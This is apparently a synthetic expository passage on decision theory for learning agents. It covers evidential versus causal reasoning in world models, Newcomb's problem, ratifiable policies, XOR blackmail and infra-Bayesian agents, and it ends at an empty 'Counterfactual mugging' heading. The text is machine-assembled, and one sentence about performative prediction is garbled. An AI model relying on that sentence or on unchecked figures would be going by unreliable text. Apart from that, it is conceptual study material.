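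Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls each for conditioning and for intervention. The agent using conditioning settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, while the agent using intervention was pulling the best arm nearly every time by the end of all three.

### The tickle defence

If the model in the box game could see what the expert saw, there would be no delusion. Some philosophers have defended EDT in much the same way, by arguing that a sufficiently self-aware agent gets no extra news from its own act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, traces this "tickle defence" to Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey. A tickle is a feeling or other sign that the agent notices before it acts. Write T for the tickle, S for the hidden state and A for the act. The defence works if

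P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

In the kitten example, suppose the parasite affects behaviour only by making its hosts fond of cats. Suppose also that 90% of carriers and 50% of non-carriers feel fond, and that agents act on the feeling except for rare slips unrelated to the parasite. About 31% of fond agents are then carriers, whether or not they pet the kitten, so EDT values petting at −2.1 and refraining at −3.1. Among the other agents, about 5% are carriers, and the values are 0.5 and −0.5. An EDT agent that knows how it feels therefore pets the kitten in both cases, as a CDT agent would.

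Eells argued that a tickle is always available to a rational agent. He assumed that a hidden cause can influence such an agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that the agent knows what these are.

A world model that sees everything the behaviour policy saw meets the screening-off condition, as long as nothing else connects the action to the hidden state. The conditional and interventional predictions are then the same, so we cannot tell from the agent's choices which decision theory it follows. The slips in the kitten example are still needed, like exploration noise in the forest, because only they provide data on fond agents that refrain.

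Fallenstein, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, applies the defence to AI, arguing that a system would know its own utility function and would choose correctly in problems like the kitten's if it updated on this knowledge. But a system can contain its utilities without its world model receiving them. MuZero's utilities are in the weights of its networks, while its dynamics function receives only a hidden state and an action. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, similarly argues that people can maximise expected utility according to their actual beliefs and desires, as decision theory requires, without knowing what those beliefs and desires are.

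Ahmed devotes a section of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* to the tickle defence, which he accepts for medical cases but denies works in general. According to the blog post, he allows that versions of the prisoner's dilemma are realistic cases in which EDT cooperates and CDT defects. Two similar players may each know their own beliefs and desires but not what their shared way of reasoning will lead them to choose, so each player's choice is evidence about the other's. Oesterheld cites Ahmed's cases in rejecting Eells's claim that the two theories always agree. These cases also limit what a world model gains from seeing all the policy's observations, because the action can still be informative about another program that reasons in the same way.

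A further objection concerns how an agent reaches self-knowledge. Brian Skyrms modelled an evidential agent that starts out undecided in Newcomb's problem and keeps adjusting its probability of taking one box. As it becomes more certain what it will do, its choice carries less news about the million. Taking one box and taking both have equal expected utility once the difference in the chance of the million is down to

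1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

Deliberation can stop at that point, with the agent almost sure to take one box. Huttegger replies that the agent has no reason to stop while its act is still evidence about the prediction. In his model, the agent keeps learning about its own inclinations until the correlation disappears, and ends up taking both boxes. He accepts that this fails if the predictor knows something about how the agent decides that the agent cannot discover by deliberating. A predictor that has run the agent's code in advance could have such knowledge.

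### Retraining on the agent's own behaviour

Many agents keep learning after they start to act, and this affects the two kinds of correlation differently. In the box game, the new records come from an agent that doesn't know where the prize is, so half of the boxes it opens contain frogs. A model trained only on these records predicts the prize with 50% probability, and one trained on equal numbers of old and new records predicts it with 75%. The correlation came from the expert's knowledge, so it fades as the expert's choices make up less of the data.

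If a predictor fills the boxes and forecasts the new agent as well as it did the old ones, the new records show the same correlation as before, and a model retrained on them learns it again. In the formula above, training on new behaviour replaces P_data with P_new, so the first bracket goes to zero while the second remains.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested retraining on a padlock game with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The model first learned from experts who always knew the full code, so it learned to predict that the lock would open once it had tried the last switches. It was then retrained on its own attempts, with the failures labelled. Delusion, measured as the divergence between the predicted and true chances of success, fell from 1.39 to 0.18,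 but the share of locks the model opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining had taught the model how often it would fail, but not the code.

The new data must contain the environment's real responses. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text goes into its training data, relearning from that text only confirms the delusions. As another remedy, they propose training the model with an expert present. The model acts, the expert reveals what it would have done, and the model learns to predict the expert's action while the game continues from the model's action. Recordings cannot replace the expert, because they don't show what would have happened after a different action. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem.

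In the forest example, retraining does not correct the model if the agent still looks at the bear before deciding whether to hug it, because the model's overestimate grows as the agent's choices improve. Retraining on new behaviour removes the error only if that behaviour no longer depends on information the model does not receive.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

A choice that occurs only once has no average outcome to compare with the model's prediction. The prediction can be compared with the outcomes of similar choices, but the result depends on which choices count as similar. In Newcomb's problem, players in general may find the million 90% of the time after taking one box, while players who reason like this agent find it 60% of the time. EDT uses the narrowest group that the agent's knowledge picks out, which may have no other members.

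The test also gives no information about an action that the agent never takes. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Starting with a diamond wins if the next two cards are also diamonds and loses otherwise. Among players who choose at random, a diamond start wins a quarter of the time. A planner that values each first card by these players' results starts with a heart and wins half its games, as predicted. It never finds out that it could win every game by choosing three diamonds. The only thing hidden here is the player's own later policy, which the model assumes is the same as an average past player's.

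Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can correct this. In their procedure, the agent imitates the successful games in its data, plays again and retrains on the results. The probability of starting with a diamond is 1/2 among the random players and falls to 1/3 when the agent first imitates their successful games. It then rises with each retraining to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, approaching 1. The proof requires that the initial policy give every action some probability. If no player in the original data starts with a diamond, the retrained agent never will either.

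Forcing the agent to try the neglected action can change what the test measures. If a coin toss makes a habitual one-boxer take both boxes, a predictor that foresaw the habit but not the toss will have put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The agent then gets $1,001,000, which is more than it would usually get by deciding to take both.

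## What an agent learns in Newcomb's problem

Some agents explore by making some of their choices at random throughout training. What such an agent learns in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor can foresee those random choices or only the agent's habits.

### Environments that respond to the policy

In standard reinforcement learning, the environment responds to the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies policy-dependent environments, in which the next state and the reward can also depend on the probabilities from which the agent draws its actions. One example is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, without other drivers knowing which. The results may favour careful driving, because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if a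 whole fleet always drives carefully, people learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. Careful driving then becomes slower and less safe than it was when the style was random.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but not the action that the agent will draw from it. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent draws.

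| | Opaque box full (probability p) | Opaque box empty (probability 1 − p) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Both boxes | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10p |

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more. The average reward of the policy itself is

p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which increases with p. The best policy always takes one box and earns 10, while always taking both earns 5.

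### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues analyse value-based learners, which have no world model. Such an agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the expected reward for each action, updates it from experience, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Let q_π(a) be the true expected reward of action a while the agent follows policy π. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best under that same policy:

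π(a) > 0 only if q_π(a) = max_b q_π(b)

The term comes from philosophy. As Bell and colleagues summarise the doctrine, a rational agent does not decide on an act if, once it has made that decision, another act would have a higher expected utility. They treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from that policy as the act.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that a value-based learner's policy can converge only to a ratifiable policy, given two conditions. First, the agent must become greedy, so that the probability of choosing an action with a clearly lower estimated value falls to zero. Second, its estimates must become accurate, so that Q approaches q_π if the policy converges to π.

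The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy settles on π, which keeps taking action a although action b has a higher expected reward under π. The estimates eventually reflect the difference, so Q(b) stays above Q(a). The probability that a greedy agent takes a then falls to zero, which contradicts the assumption that π keeps taking it.

In Newcomb's problem with these rewards, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. A learner that meets the two conditions and settles on a policy therefore earns 5 instead of 10.

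The agent must keep trying every action for its estimates to be accurate. For an agent that stops exploring, Bell and colleagues prove only that all the actions it still takes must have equal expected rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition, so an agent can settle on taking one box if it stops trying to take both before it learns how much that pays.

### Learners that never settle

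A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects to find the traveller. Bell and colleagues set the reward at 10 for escaping and 0 for dying. If the policy stays with probability d, the expected reward is 10(1 − d) for staying and 10d for fleeing. Only d = ½ is ratifiable, and it is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

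An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from rare random exploration, never chooses the two cities with equal probability. Whichever city it favours yields a low reward, so that city's estimate falls until the agent switches, and the policy never converges. A softmax agent, whose action probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, can do better. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5, the ratifiable policy is to flee with probability 2/3. In simulations, softmax agents reliably reached this policy if their randomness decreased slowly enough.

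Bell and colleagues also constructed a game with three actions, the Repellor Problem. Its only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of one third, but the rewards push the agent away from that policy when it gets close. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent whose randomness slowly falls to zero almost surely never converges in this game.

### From learned values to a learned model

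Bell and colleagues left agents with world models to future work, but little in their argument is specific to model-free agents. A planner that looks one step ahead can use a learned reward model r̂(a) in place of Q(a). It picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so it is greedy. If its policy settles while it continues to explore and retrain, records from the settled policy eventually outnumber all earlier ones, and r̂(a) approaches q_π(a). The proof then applies unchanged, so the planner can settle only on a ratifiable policy.

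Longer plans also require predictions of the next state. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) cover this case in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. V(π′; π) is the return of policy π′ in the environment that results when the agent deploys π. A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π; π), its return in the environment it brings about. It is performatively stable if no other policy would do better in that environment. They study an agent that repeatedly deploys a policy, lets the environment respond, and finds the best policy for the changed environment. With a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions, this process converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective, provided the penalty is large enough relative to how strongly the environment responds.

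*Performative Prediction*, an earlier paper on predictions that change what they predict, describes such retraining as *Performative Prediction* (2020) applies it to reinforcement learning: the agent collects a batch of data under one policy and then finds the best policy for that batch offline. A planner with a periodically retrained world model works in the same way. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent has deployed a policy with probability p of taking one box, the value of switching to probability p′ appears to be

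V(p′; p) = p′ · 10p + (1 − p′) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 10p − 5p′

The planner calculates a loss of 5 from raising p′ from 0 to 1, because the model holds the predictor's response fixed. If the predictor responds to the new policy, p′ = p and the value is 5 + 5p, so the same change gains 5. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) give an algorithm that estimates how the value changes when the environment responds to the policy. It compares slightly different policies, each in the environment it brings about. They prove that the algorithm reaches the optimal policy for an objective that also rewards randomness in the policy, if that reward is large enough relative to the environment's response.

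The theorem does not carry over to every planner:

- If training stops, the predictions stay as the old data left them, and the planner can take one box forever.
- If the agent stops exploring, its prediction for the untried action may never become accurate.
- MuZero samples its training moves from visit counts and searches where its policy prior directs it, so it need not choose the action with the highest prediction.
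- A model that takes the agent's policy as an input can predict a different reward for the same action under different policies. Bell and colleagues mention this approach as a possible way around the problem.

### Does taking one box bring the money?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who works on learning theory, had argued for what looks like the opposite conclusion. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she claimed that any reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to take one box if Newcomb's problem repeats, because that choice gives it the money. The agent learns a model in which taking one box causes the money to appear. Its observations fit this model, even though the choice does not physically cause the money to appear.

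Kosoy used the example to criticise how philosophers approach decision theory, which is to assume a particular kind of model, such as a causal graph, and ask how to decide with it. She objected that a kind of model is meaningful only together with an algorithm for learning it. She thought reinforcement learning looks like CDT because its models treat actions as having no causes. Finnveden thought that learners without a world model end up following EDT in most or all situations. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, similarly shows that an agent follows EDT if it repeats whatever earned high rewards in similar past problems.

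Kosoy's claim and Bell's theorem are compatible because they concern different predictors. Suppose the predictor forecasts the action itself, including any random choice, and is right with probability c. With Bell's rewards, the expected values are

one box: 10c

both boxes: 15(1 − c) + 5c = 15 − 10c

If the predictor forecasts the agent's actual action with accuracy c, the expected rewards depend only on the action, and Bell and colleagues note that such a problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Taking one box is better when c is above 0.75. With a perfect predictor, the agent always gets 10 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, even when it explores at random. Taking one box is then ratifiable, and an ordinary learner should find it. If the predictor forecasts only the policy, an agent that nearly always takes one box usually gets 15 when it happens to try both.

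Kosoy drew this distinction in the discussion. She wrote that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits, and that a predictor responding to the agent's probabilities is harder to learn about. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities. A predictor could forecast MuZero's move in training by running the program with the same random seed. If it had only the visit counts, it could forecast only the policy.

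The kind of predictor also determines which probability the world model learns from exploration. If the predictor knows only the policy and the policy stays constant, the random draw that selects the action is independent of what is in the box. The conditional prediction then equals the interventional one, and the planner chooses as CDT recommends. If the predictor foresees the draw, the correlation between action and money remains despite the randomisation, and the same training gives the planner the probabilities that EDT uses.

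### One planner with two sets of data

Even when the predictor knows only the policy, a planner can come to take one box if its training data mix several policies. The following calculation is original and uses Bell's rewards. Suppose two earlier agents played equally many rounds, and one took a single box 90% of the time while the other did so 10% of the time. The world model trains on all the records but does not receive the identity of the agent. Of the rounds in which an agent took one box, 90% came from the first agent, whose opaque box was usually full. The model therefore predicts

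one box: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

both boxes: 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.8

and the planner takes one box. If the same network trains only on the first agent's records, it predicts 9 for one box and 14 for both, and the planner takes both. The planner's code is identical, but the choice flips.

The earlier agent's policy influenced both the action and the contents of the box, so it is a confounder, and the model has no data on it. Backdoor adjustment would remove the resulting correlation. If the programmer recorded which agent played and gave the two equal weight in the average, the predictions would be 5 for one box and 10 for both. This kind of adjustment prevented a bad decision in the forest game, but in Newcomb's problem it makes the planner take both boxes. That earns 5 per round instead of 10 if the predictor forecasts the new planner as well as it did the earlier agents.

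The policies have to differ a lot for the correlation to outweigh the 5 in the transparent box. If they take one box with probabilities ½ + d and ½ − d, the predicted advantage of taking one box is 40d² − 5. This is positive only if d is above about 0.354, so one policy must take one box more than about 85% of the time and the other less than about 15%.

As new data arrive, the agent's choice depends on how long the training code keeps old records. The table assumes 1,000 rounds from each earlier agent, a predictor that knows the current policy in every round, and an agent that explores by taking its less favoured action 1% of the time. When the training code keeps all records, it retrains the model after every round.

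| Records kept | Exploration | Trained at first on both agents | Trained at first on the 90% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | One box always | Both boxes for about 125 rounds, then one box always |
| All | 1% | One box nearly always | Both boxes for about 130 rounds, then one box nearly always |
| Newest batch only | 1% | One box until the first retraining, then both | Both boxes throughout |

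If the model is trained only on the newest batch, and the planner takes one box 99% of the time, the model soon predicts a payoff of 9.9 for taking one box and 14.9 for taking both. The planner then switches to taking both. After the next batch, the model predicts 0.1 and 5.1, so the planner keeps taking both, as the theorem leads one to expect.

With all records and exploration, the planner that started from both agents' data takes one box for about 61,000 rounds. By then it has also taken both boxes about 610 times by chance, mostly finding the opaque box full, and its estimated reward for taking both has risen to match its estimate for taking one. The planner switches to both boxes, and the predictor responds by leaving the opaque box empty. One or two rounds with a reward of about 5 lower the estimate for both boxes, and the planner returns to one box. After that, roughly one deliberate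 choice of both boxes follows each exploratory one. The agent's policy never settles, but it takes one box about 98% of the time and averages a reward of about 9.9.

This does not violate Bell's theorem, which applies only to policies that converge. Bell and colleagues also studied how often each action occurs when a policy does not converge. If exploration fades but never ends, two actions can both keep a lasting share of the rounds only if always taking one would earn as much as always taking the other. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so if the shares settle at all, one action's share must approach 100%. Their conditions do not rule out one-boxing as that action.

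### XOR blackmail

An agent can also lose money by learning that an action goes with good outcomes. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cause $1,000,000 in damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer writes a letter stating that either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends the letter only if this statement is true.

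Once the letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying, because payment is evidence that the house is free of termites. CDT recommends refusing, because payment does not remove termites. Owners who pay receive the letter 99% of the time, and owners who refuse receive it 1% of the time. The average losses are

paying: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

refusing: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) argues that the usual defences of EDT do not help here. The correlation is perfect, so it remains even if the agent knows itself completely. Ratification also fails, because an EDT agent that knew it was going to pay would still endorse paying.

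As before, what a learner would do depends on the predictor. The next table shows the expected result of each action after a letter arrives, for an agent that habitually takes one action and occasionally tries the other.

| What the blackmailer forecasts | Agent's habit | Result of paying | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit only | Paying | −$1,000 | $0 |
| The habit only | Refusing | −$1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
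| Every action, including random ones | Either | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

If the blackmailer forecasts only the habit, refusing saves $1,000 under either habit, so the learner should learn to refuse. If the blackmailer foresees every action, the learner finds that the house is always sound when it pays, so it pays. The model's predictions after a letter are correct, but they omit that paying makes letters more frequent. The kind of predictor that leads an agent to learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem therefore also leads it to learn to give in to blackmail. Kosoy accepted that ordinary reinforcement learning guarantees little in the repeated version of this problem.

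### Predictors that learn and predictors that read code

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, agreed with Kosoy that decision theory should not ignore learning, but he doubted that a learner would always settle on one box. He asked about a predictor that learns over time and is much slower than the agent. Whether the agent is taking one box or both, the hypothesis that the other choice would earn more looks attractive. He worried that the agent might settle on both boxes or never settle at all. Two years later, Bell and colleagues proved that some learners cannot converge.

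Kosoy replied that what the agent learns depends on how the predictor makes its prediction. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will learn to take one box, because doing so for long enough causes the predictor to fill that box. If the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will learn to take both.

A predictor that learns from past choices gives the agent a causal reason to take one box, because each choice affects later predictions. Suppose the predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice, and the opaque box is now full. With Bell's rewards and a discount factor γ, always taking one box is worth 10 / (1 − γ), and always taking both is worth 15 + 5γ / (1 − γ). Always taking one box is better when γ is above 0.5, so a causal agent that plans ahead would do so, provided that its model receives the previous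 action. One-boxing in such repeated play is therefore not evidence that the agent reasons evidentially.

Demski objected that an agent that discounts the future steeply would take both boxes. Kosoy thought this was correct for such an agent, because it prefers the immediate gain. Demski then supposed that the predictor has the agent's source code and is likely to be right even in the first round. An agent that predictably takes one box would do better in that round, so steep discounting cannot justify taking both. The same problem arises in a final round, when there are no later predictions to influence.

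Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor will be right the first time. If the agent learns this from meeting many predictors, she argued, it will again learn a model in which taking one box causes the predictor to cooperate. Demski suggested that the agent could also practise on smaller problems and learn to commit early in its deliberation, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy then described a setting in which the predictor simulates the agent successfully unless the agent runs programs that require too much computation to simulate. The agent can learn that the predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and avoids such programs.

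### Infra-Bayesian agents

Kosoy proposes to remedy XOR blackmail with an agent that learns incomplete models. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about its environment a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold hypotheses that leave parts of the environment unspecified, without assigning probabilities to the possibilities. It assumes the worst case that such a hypothesis allows and chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result.

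In XOR blackmail, one incomplete model has termites occurring 1% of the time whatever the agent does, and does not specify when letters arrive. It guarantees an average loss of at most $10,000 if the agent refuses to pay. In another incomplete model, there are never termites when the agent pays after a letter. This model also fits the observations, but it does not constrain what happens in rounds without a letter, so in its worst case the house is ruined every time. The first model gives the better guarantee, and an agent that can learn it ends up refusing.

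The later paper *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* includes the predictor's forecast of the agent's policy in the model's state. If the agent's action contradicts the forecast, that branch ends and adds nothing to the loss, so a false forecast never raises the worst-case loss. The resulting model of Newcomb's problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment where taking one box leads to a full box and taking both leads to an empty one. This makes precise Kosoy's idea that the agent treats its choice as the cause of the money. In XOR blackmail, where a loss of 1 stands for $1,000,000, the worst-case loss is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. To do nearly as well as the best policy, an agent with these models among its hypotheses must learn to take one box and refuse the blackmailer.

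In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, reported the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. In their Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10 or 0 and taking both pays 11 or 1. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy's probability p of taking one box and forecasts one box with probability

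p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

An agent that raises p from 0 to 1 loses the 1 in the transparent box but raises the expected contents of the opaque box by 10(2α − 1), so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy on both sides of this threshold. The same approach found the best policies in Death in Damascus, some of which require randomising.

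Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full reward table and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not learn any of this. Its worst-case reasoning also made no difference in Newcomb's problem, because the only remaining uncertainty was chance. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser that compared the same policies using the same model would have made the same choice.

An experiment tested learning in a game without a predictor. One option gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the first option occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky had a catastrophe rate of 65% and a median regret of 609.6. The infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4% and a median regret of 9.6, the same as a greedy Bayesian agent with accurate expectations. When only 1% of worlds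 were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the accurate Bayesian agent.

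## What the planner's code decides

In the forest game and in Newcomb's problem, the same planner chose differently when its world model was learned from different data. Rewriting the planner's code while leaving the trained network unchanged can also change which action the agent takes. The new code can combine, reweight or ignore the network's predictions, but it can't recover information they don't contain.

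### Whether the candidate action counts as evidence

Most world models predict only what happens to the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents whose model also predicts the agent's own actions. They call these agents embedded because each treats itself as part of the world it is learning about.

The team calls each hypothesis in such a model a universe, and each universe covers both the agent's behaviour and the environment's responses. Let h be the history of past actions and observations. Universe λ gives probability λ(a | h) to the agent's next action and λ(e | h, a) to the observation and reward that follow. The agent gives each universe a weight w(λ | h), the probability it currently assigns to being in that universe.

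To plan, the code needs a function that takes an action and returns the probabilities of its outcomes. It can extract one from this joint model in two ways:

conditioning: P_a(e) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

intervening: P_a(e) = Σ_λ w(λ | h) · λ(e | h, a)

When the code conditions, it first updates the weights on the candidate action, as though it had just learned that the agent took it:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / Σ_λ′ w(λ′ | h) · λ′(a | h)

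When the code intervenes, it skips this update.

Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. It gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Its model contains two universes with a weight of ½ each, one where both cooperate and one where both defect.

| Code | Chance that the copy cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
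|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 1 if the agent cooperates, 0 if it defects | 3 | 1 |
| Intervening | ½ either way | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 |

The agent cooperates under one rule and defects under the other, even though the universes and their weights are the same. To intervene, the code also needs each universe to predict what would follow an action that the agent never takes there. Meulemans and colleagues' universes for repeated games do this by giving each player a separate policy, so the copy's move stays the same whatever the agent does.

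The update makes a difference only because the weights link the agent's behaviour to the copy's. If the model had four universes, one for each combination of moves and each weighted ¼, conditioning would also give 1.5 and 3. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment, it makes exactly the same choices under conditioning as an ordinary agent that leaves itself out of its model.

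Conditioning was chosen for two practical reasons. It lets agents cooperate in ways that causal decision theory rules out, and it suits today's foundation models and world models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. Neither reason shows that conditioning is correct, since the first assumes that cooperating is the right result and the second concerns convenience.

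Their philosophical argument is stronger. An intervention represents an action that comes from outside a system and shifts it away from its default behaviour. An embedded agent's deliberation is already part of the universe, so its choice doesn't come from outside, and treating it as an intervention would throw away accurate information about agents that reason similarly. This argument requires the model to describe the agent that is choosing. In the box game with the prize and the frog, the records described an expert instead, and a new agent's choices did depart from them.

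The team's convergence theorem addresses this problem by showing that if the agent gives some weight to the true universe, including its own planning procedure, its predictions become accurate along the history that actually occurs. However, the ideal agents the team constructs to meet this condition are incomputable, and the team expects practical approximations to violate it.

### Conditioning does not guarantee cooperation

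In another example, two identical agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other player being a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. With these payoffs, an agent that conditions on its own action cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

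Let m_k be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects in each of the first k rounds against a player who also defects. After k rounds in which both defected, the probability of a copy is

α / [α + (1 − α) · m_k]

Joint defection is evidence that the other agent is a copy, because it requires only one defecting policy if the agents are copies and two if they are not. Suppose the prior probability of a copy, α, is 0.1, and the prior probability that a policy defects in all of the first k rounds, m_k, halves with each of the first few rounds. The probability of a copy then rises to 0.47 after three rounds of joint defection and 0.64 after four, which is enough for both agents to cooperate from the fifth round on. If α is too small, they defect forever. A planner that treated its actions as interventions would defect in every round, whatever the value of α.

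The agent's beliefs therefore matter even when the programmer has chosen conditioning. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. For example, the agent may believe that any departure from its habits is strong evidence that it is in a universe with low rewards. It then never departs from them, so it never tests the belief, as in the five-and-ten problem.

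Code that intervenes on the next action can either treat earlier actions as evidence or ignore them. In the sequential causal theory of Everitt and colleagues, past actions remain evidence about the hidden state. Meulemans and colleagues describe intervening as updating on observations alone. Suppose an agent that intervenes on its next action has already petted the kitten and can now buy a cure for the parasite at a cost of 2.5 units of utility. Everitt's causal agent puts the chance of infection at 31%, expects to lose 3.1 without the cure, and buys it. An agent that never treats its own actions as evidence keeps the chance at 20%, expects to lose 2, and declines.

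### Why a single network leaves little to intervene on

Most trained world models consist of a single network that takes the observations and an action and returns a prediction, not a list of universes with separate weights. Through training, that prediction already includes the update on the action. In the copy case, a well-trained network would return 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. To turn these into 1.5 and 3, the planner's code would need the weights before the update and each universe's own prediction, and the network outputs neither.

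Everitt and colleagues show how this information can disappear. Take any model with several hidden states. One can construct another model that has a single hidden state and gives the same probabilities to every sequence of actions and observations. An evidential agent chooses the same way with either model. A causal agent can change its choice, because in the new model the only hidden state has probability 1 before and after the update:

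P(s | h, a) = P(s | h) = 1

When the model has only one hidden state, intervening on the action gives the same result as conditioning on it. The same is true of a network that outputs only conditional predictions, so adding a line of code that declares the action to be an intervention would not change the result.

As in the box game, the numbers fit more than one causal explanation. Suppose the opponent watches the agent's move and then makes the same one, instead of being a copy of the agent. A network trained on such games would again return 3 and 1, but now cooperating causes the opponent to cooperate, so a causal agent should cooperate too.

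A network that also predicts the agent's own action gives the programmer slightly more to work with. In the copy case, this self-model gives each action a probability of ½. Averaging over both actions gives the chance that the copy cooperates:

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

If the network predicts the copy's move separately from the reward, the code can use the same probability, ½, for both actions and apply the payoffs, which gives 1.5 and 3. The programmer has to know that the agent's move does not affect the copy's, because the same code would give the wrong answer against an opponent that watches and imitates the agent. Backdoor adjustment in the forest game also relied on the programmer knowing that exploration noise was independent of the bear.

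### Single actions or whole policies

An evidential planner can condition on the next action alone or on everything it plans to do. Everitt and colleagues define a theory for each option. Let m be the last step of the agent's life. The two theories predict the next observation e_t with

action-evidential: P(e_t | h, a_t)

policy-evidential: P(e_t | h, the agent follows π from step t to step m)

Causal theory does not require this distinction. Intervening on a later action provides no evidence about anything earlier, and the team proves that intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction as intervening on the next action. The team implemented all three theories and ran them on five problems.

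| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb's problem with a contract offered before the prediction | decline, one box | decline, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb's problem with a chance to look inside | do not look, one box | do not look, one box | indifferent about looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | do not pet | do not pet | pet |
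| Kitten with a doctor | see the doctor, do not pet | skip the doctor, do not pet | see the doctor, pet |

The two evidential theories differ only in the last problem. Before it can meet a kitten, the agent may pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent already takes into account that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. This is evidence that it is healthy, so the doctor seems a waste of money. The action-evidential agent does not count this evidence until it meets a kitten, so it pays the doctor.

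In the contract problem, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The fine is larger than the $1,000 gained by taking the second box, so an agent that has signed does better with one box. A causal agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction, because signing then causes the predictor to fill the opaque box. With a nearly perfect predictor, it ends up with about $700,000. The evidential agents get about $1,000,000 without a contract, since they would take one box anyway.

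The evidential agents refuse to look inside the opaque box, preferring to take one box without knowing what it contains. They predict that they would take both boxes if they looked, because their choice would no longer be evidence about the contents.

All three theories require a plan to remain the best one at every later point. Without this requirement, a policy-evidential agent that dislikes rain might plan to do something wildly out of character if it rains. Conditioning on that plan would make rain less probable, because histories with rain would then contain very unlikely actions. But once it was raining, the agent would have no reason to carry out the plan, so the requirement rules it out.

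### Counterfactual mugging

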